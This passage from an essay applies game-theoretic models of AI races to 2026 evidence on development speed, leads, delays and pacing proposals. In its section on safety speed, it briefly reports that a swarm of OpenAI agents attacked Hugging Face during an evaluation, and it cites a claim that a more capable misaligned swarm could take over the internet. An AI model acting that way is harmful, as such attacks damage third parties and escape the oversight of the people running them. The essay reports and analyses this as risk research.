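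The paper calls the situation in the last row the saviour's trap. A player who thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's expects more danger if it holds back. Because a catastrophe would hurt both players, it moves sooner, and it races harder the more it fears one. If both players think their own precautions are better, at least one of them is wrong.

The model in *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, is close to the first row, because a firm that stops at the ceiling can count on its rival to stop too. Gan's model is in between. When one lab slows down, the others carry on, but the risk still falls because each lab adds its own hazard. In the small model at the start of this section, a firm's precautions matter whenever it wins. With three firms and scarce resources, raising the loss from half the prize to ten times the prize cuts the risk from 32 to 5 percent (own calculation).

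In Polborn's model, the least careful player determines the risk, so a player facing reckless rivals loses strength by being careful without making anyone safer. Full recklessness by everyone is therefore always an equilibrium. A more cautious equilibrium may also exist, because when all players are equally careful, any player that loosens its restrictions increases the risk. This cautious equilibrium holds less often when a small advantage decides the contest.

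His historical example depends on the same belief. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance were more than about three in a million. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that a similar fear had contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue a bomb. If so, American restraint would have lowered the risk rather than just shifting it to a rival (own inference).

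*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* attributes its disagreement with the RAND paper to timing, because the RAND model describes players before a race begins, whereas its own players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. But an ongoing race doesn't by itself make the rival's next move certain. In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms are racing from the start, and each can still end the race. The model in *Strategic Preemption* needs the stronger assumption that a rival will deploy at once whatever the first player does.

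Whether holding back reduces the danger also affects whether a smaller AI disaster would slow a race by making people fear a larger one. The suicide-region model predicts that the smaller disaster would have little effect unless it led governments to change the payoffs, because D cancels out whatever its size. If holding back does reduce the danger, a higher D strengthens the case for holding back.

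Monitoring can change the belief directly. A player who knows its rival is years from a usable system can wait without expecting the rival to deploy instead. According to the same paper, this works only early in a race, because a follower who later learns that the leader is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system, much like the follower that gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model.

The paper's other two remedies change the payoffs rather than beliefs. One is a penalty that only the player who deploys pays. To match the planner's threshold, it must be twice D, or 400 in the example with p at 80 percent. The paper concedes that nobody could post collateral for twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends smaller penalties for disasters the world would survive. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the same example, the loser would have to receive about 44 percent of the value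 of safe AGI for the players to wait as long as the planner would (own calculation). With an equal split, neither player would want to go first at any value.

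## What is known about speed, leads and delays in the present AI race

Applying the models to real companies requires knowing the developers' top speed, the safety speed, the gaps between developers, and the delay before rivals notice a change. As of late 2026, there is fairly good evidence on how fast capability is advancing, but much less on gaps and delays. There is no accepted measure of the safety speed.

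### Capability speed

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where staff of the evaluator METR worked from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's judgement that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index that combines benchmark results into one score, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

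METR's older measure, the length of task that AI can reliably complete alone, also shows faster progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this length has been doubling about every four months instead of every seven, which is 1.75 times as fast (own calculation).

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic, though it calls this very uncertain. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This share cannot be converted into a speedup, because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

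In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested one part of research, the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

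In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed within weeks or the two statements were based on different standards.

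The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research, so the forecast adds little independent information about the current speed of progress.

All of these figures measure how fast developers chose to go, but the race models take the fastest speed they could have reached as an input. If companies are already holding back, that top speed is higher than the measured one. It may also depend on how advanced the frontier is. If better AI systems speed up research, a lab that holds its frontier back also slows its future progress, an effect missing from Fudenberg and Koh's game (own inference).

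Even the lower estimates would matter if safety did not speed up too. In the earlier constant-hazard example, tied firms could pace only if their top speed was no higher than 0.80. METR's estimate for all developers together is a 1.4-fold acceleration, which would raise a top speed of 0.60 to 0.84, above that limit (own calculation). Nobody knows where real developers are on that scale.

### Safety speed

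Anthropic's September measurements cover how much research is led by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. The oversight measurement is the closest to a measure of safety, but it covers only how much of the agents' activity the company can check and stop. It does not give the safety threshold, which is the capability level at which those checks would fail. Computing power spent on safety is an input, and the same amount could produce a large advance in safety or none.

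Evidence on whether developers are already above the threshold is also ambiguous. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. METR adds that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Companies use such thresholds to decide when to take more care, and a model can cross one while existing safeguards still work.

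When the hazard is constant, whether pacing is possible depends on the difference between m and g, which nobody can calculate without a measure of safety speed.

Amodei's argument for slowing down now also conflicts with the assumption that safety advances at a fixed speed. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks, whereas they can learn a lot from today's models. If he is right, safety advanced slowly when frontier models were weaker. A pause then would have lengthened the wait without raising the threshold much, and an extra year or two now would be far more useful.

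### Gaps between developers

In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. These scores rank the labs, but they do not convert into months of lead or into the units of profit and hazard used in race models.

In METR's data, progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 at Anthropic and 1.4 across all developers, which might mean that the leader is pulling away. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The threat to race in Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on the assumption that labs have equal top speeds, which would be false if the labs' speeds really do differ.

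The clearest difference between the United States and China is in computing power. Anthropic argues, in an essay on two scenarios for 2028, that American companies have given democracies a substantial lead in computing power, and that democracies' main task is not to squander it. But a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in capability, because a follower can use chips more efficiently or copy what the leader has found.

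The size of the lead limits how much time one side can gain by slowing down alone. A country six months ahead can delay a dangerous capability by at most six months before its rival reaches it, assuming the rival's speed doesn't change. If the leader halves its speed, the rival catches up in a year (own calculation). Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so either the lead must be that long or the rival must slow down too.

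### Delays

In Fudenberg and Koh's extension, the delay is the time between a lab developing a model and releasing it, and pacing at intermediate hazards fails if this delay is too long. A related delay is the time between a change inside a lab and an outsider's account of it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR published its review of the company's mid-July 2026 models on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. At 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, 16 weeks bring as much progress as seven months did before (own calculation).

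The public account was also incomplete. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The private version of that report put the central estimate just below twofold and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing information that could accelerate other developers.

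Under any pacing agreement, details that would reassure a rival may also help it catch up. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. If an evaluator could likewise confirm that a lab was keeping to an agreed speed, rivals would not need the details (own inference).

### What the proposals would change

Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Doing so would shorten the delay, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a shorter delay helps only at intermediate hazards. Limits on the rate of progress would affect speed directly, though Amodei acknowledges that some forms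 of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a law that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

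Olle Häggström, a critic who wants development to stop, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to what Amodei hoped for (own calculation).

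Even these totals are too high, because a lab can keep using its previous model while it waits. If each new model makes research 20 percent faster than the last, a 14-day wait sets research back by only about 2.3 days, and a 90-day wait by 15 (own calculation). The limit therefore has the most effect when each new model is a large improvement, which is also when self-improvement is most worrying.

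In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an approach closer to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense. Each lab would adopt limits based on measures of its models, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. One measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. He points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A lab could therefore stay within a loss limit and still become much more capable (own inference). The milestones would also need to track real safety, or labs could pass them without changing the true threshold.

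The *Pacing the Frontier* statement changes only what developers expect of each other, not any of the four inputs. Those expectations matter at intermediate hazards. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, covers safety practices but sets no speed limit. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Accord could raise the safety speed or lower the hazard, but in Gan's model labs use part of any such improvement to go faster.

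### Chip controls and the follower's speed

Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends those controls to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to computing power from overseas data centres.

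Whether a slower follower makes the leader more careful depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wider gap lets the leader take more precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the leader's restraint depends partly on the follower's ability to race in response. If the follower's top speed is f and the hazard λ0 is constant, a leader keeps to an agreement to pace only when

λ0 ≥ α(m − g) − β(f − g)

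With α = 2, β = 1, m = 0.70 and g = 0.5, pacing is worthwhile at any hazard of 0.2 or more if the follower can go as fast as the leader. If the follower's top speed falls to 0.5, the hazard has to be at least 0.4 (own calculation), because the leader has less to fear from the follower's response and so gains more by breaking away.

This result depends on the assumption that the follower cannot cause a disaster itself. If a careless follower is the main danger, as it can be in Stafford and colleagues' model, slowing it down may reduce the risk even if the leader does not slow down. Advocates of controls also want to prevent an authoritarian state from winning, and these models of races between companies do not include the harm from that outcome.

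### Who gains from a slowdown

Karpf objects that the company asking for a slowdown is winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's first essay appeared. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, so he mainly objects to who would set the pace.

The models support part of this objection. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's game pace themselves only because it is in their interest, and an agreement that keeps the gap fixed leaves the follower permanently behind. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model goes further and supports limiting the number of competitors. Protecting incumbents therefore helps make restraint stable, but neither model includes the harm from higher prices or lost innovation. A regulator could impose the same pace without letting the leading firms choose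 it.

Others fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to a roadmap towards superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to do so. The objection to slowing down is strongest if China will race whatever the United States does, but if China's speed depends on what it expects from the United States, an American attempt to stay ahead could lead China to speed up.

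### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when this description fits two countries. Each chooses a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A country on the baseline path has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore pays when

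(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.6. If c is below 1.6, accelerating is always better. If c is higher, the countries are in a coordination game, with one equilibrium where both go slowly and another where both accelerate (own calculation). Both accelerating is an equilibrium at any c, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs c whatever it does.

A similar argument for a complete halt needs only the probability of catastrophe, p. Suppose that a safe win is worth V, a catastrophe costs D, and nothing changes if nobody builds the technology. Building it alone pays only if (1 − p)V is larger than pD, or

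p < V/(V + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a halt is an equilibrium whenever the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, the risk must be at least 50 percent. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

Abraham and colleagues account for speed by letting countries choose a path that they follow until AGI arrives, earning some income along the way. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the income from going slowly can be a strong reason for restraint. If the chance is 50 percent, the income advantage of going slowly must be nine times as large to offset the same temptation to accelerate (own calculation). Faster progress makes cooperation harder in this model because countries have less time to earn that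 income.

These one-shot games assume that each country chooses without seeing the other's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's basic game, firms respond to each other immediately, and two tied firms are never in a prisoner's dilemma because they either prefer racing together or can sustain pacing together. The dilemma appears when one firm's breakaway stays hidden for longer than the firms can tolerate (own inference). Better monitoring could therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game without changing the technology or anyone's values.

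### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Racing against a paused rival is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. The winner of a safe race gets a payoff of 1, the loser gets 1 − W, and both states lose C if there is a catastrophe.

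The table applies their formulas to the case where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and small differences in capability matter a great deal. A leader 0.2 ahead in capability has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice (own calculation).

| Cost of a catastrophe, C | Tied states | One state leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
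| 6 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the cost is 3, a lead raises the minimum disaster risk from zero to about 6 percent, because the follower races for a 38 percent chance of winning. When the cost is 6, a lead lowers the maximum risk from 15 percent to zero, because the leader is confident enough to pause whatever its rival does, so the follower pauses too (own calculation).

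Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments, experts and the public increasingly take loss of control seriously. In their model, however, racing becomes more attractive as technological uncertainty falls. Halving this uncertainty from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the cost at which tied states can first agree to pause from about 0.8 to 1.6 (own calculation). Rapid progress could therefore make states more willing to pause by increasing their fear of superintelligence, but less willing by making them more certain that somebody can build it.

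A "pause" in these equations is also weaker than a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk. The model therefore shows when states would choose slower, perfectly safe development if it were available. If a moratorium instead means that nobody builds superintelligence and each state gets zero, then with W = 1 and the same 15 percent risk, the moratorium is an equilibrium only if C is at least 5.7, whatever the gap. It also remains an equilibrium for both states to race, however large C is, because a state that stops alone can no longer win safely in its rival's place (own calculation).
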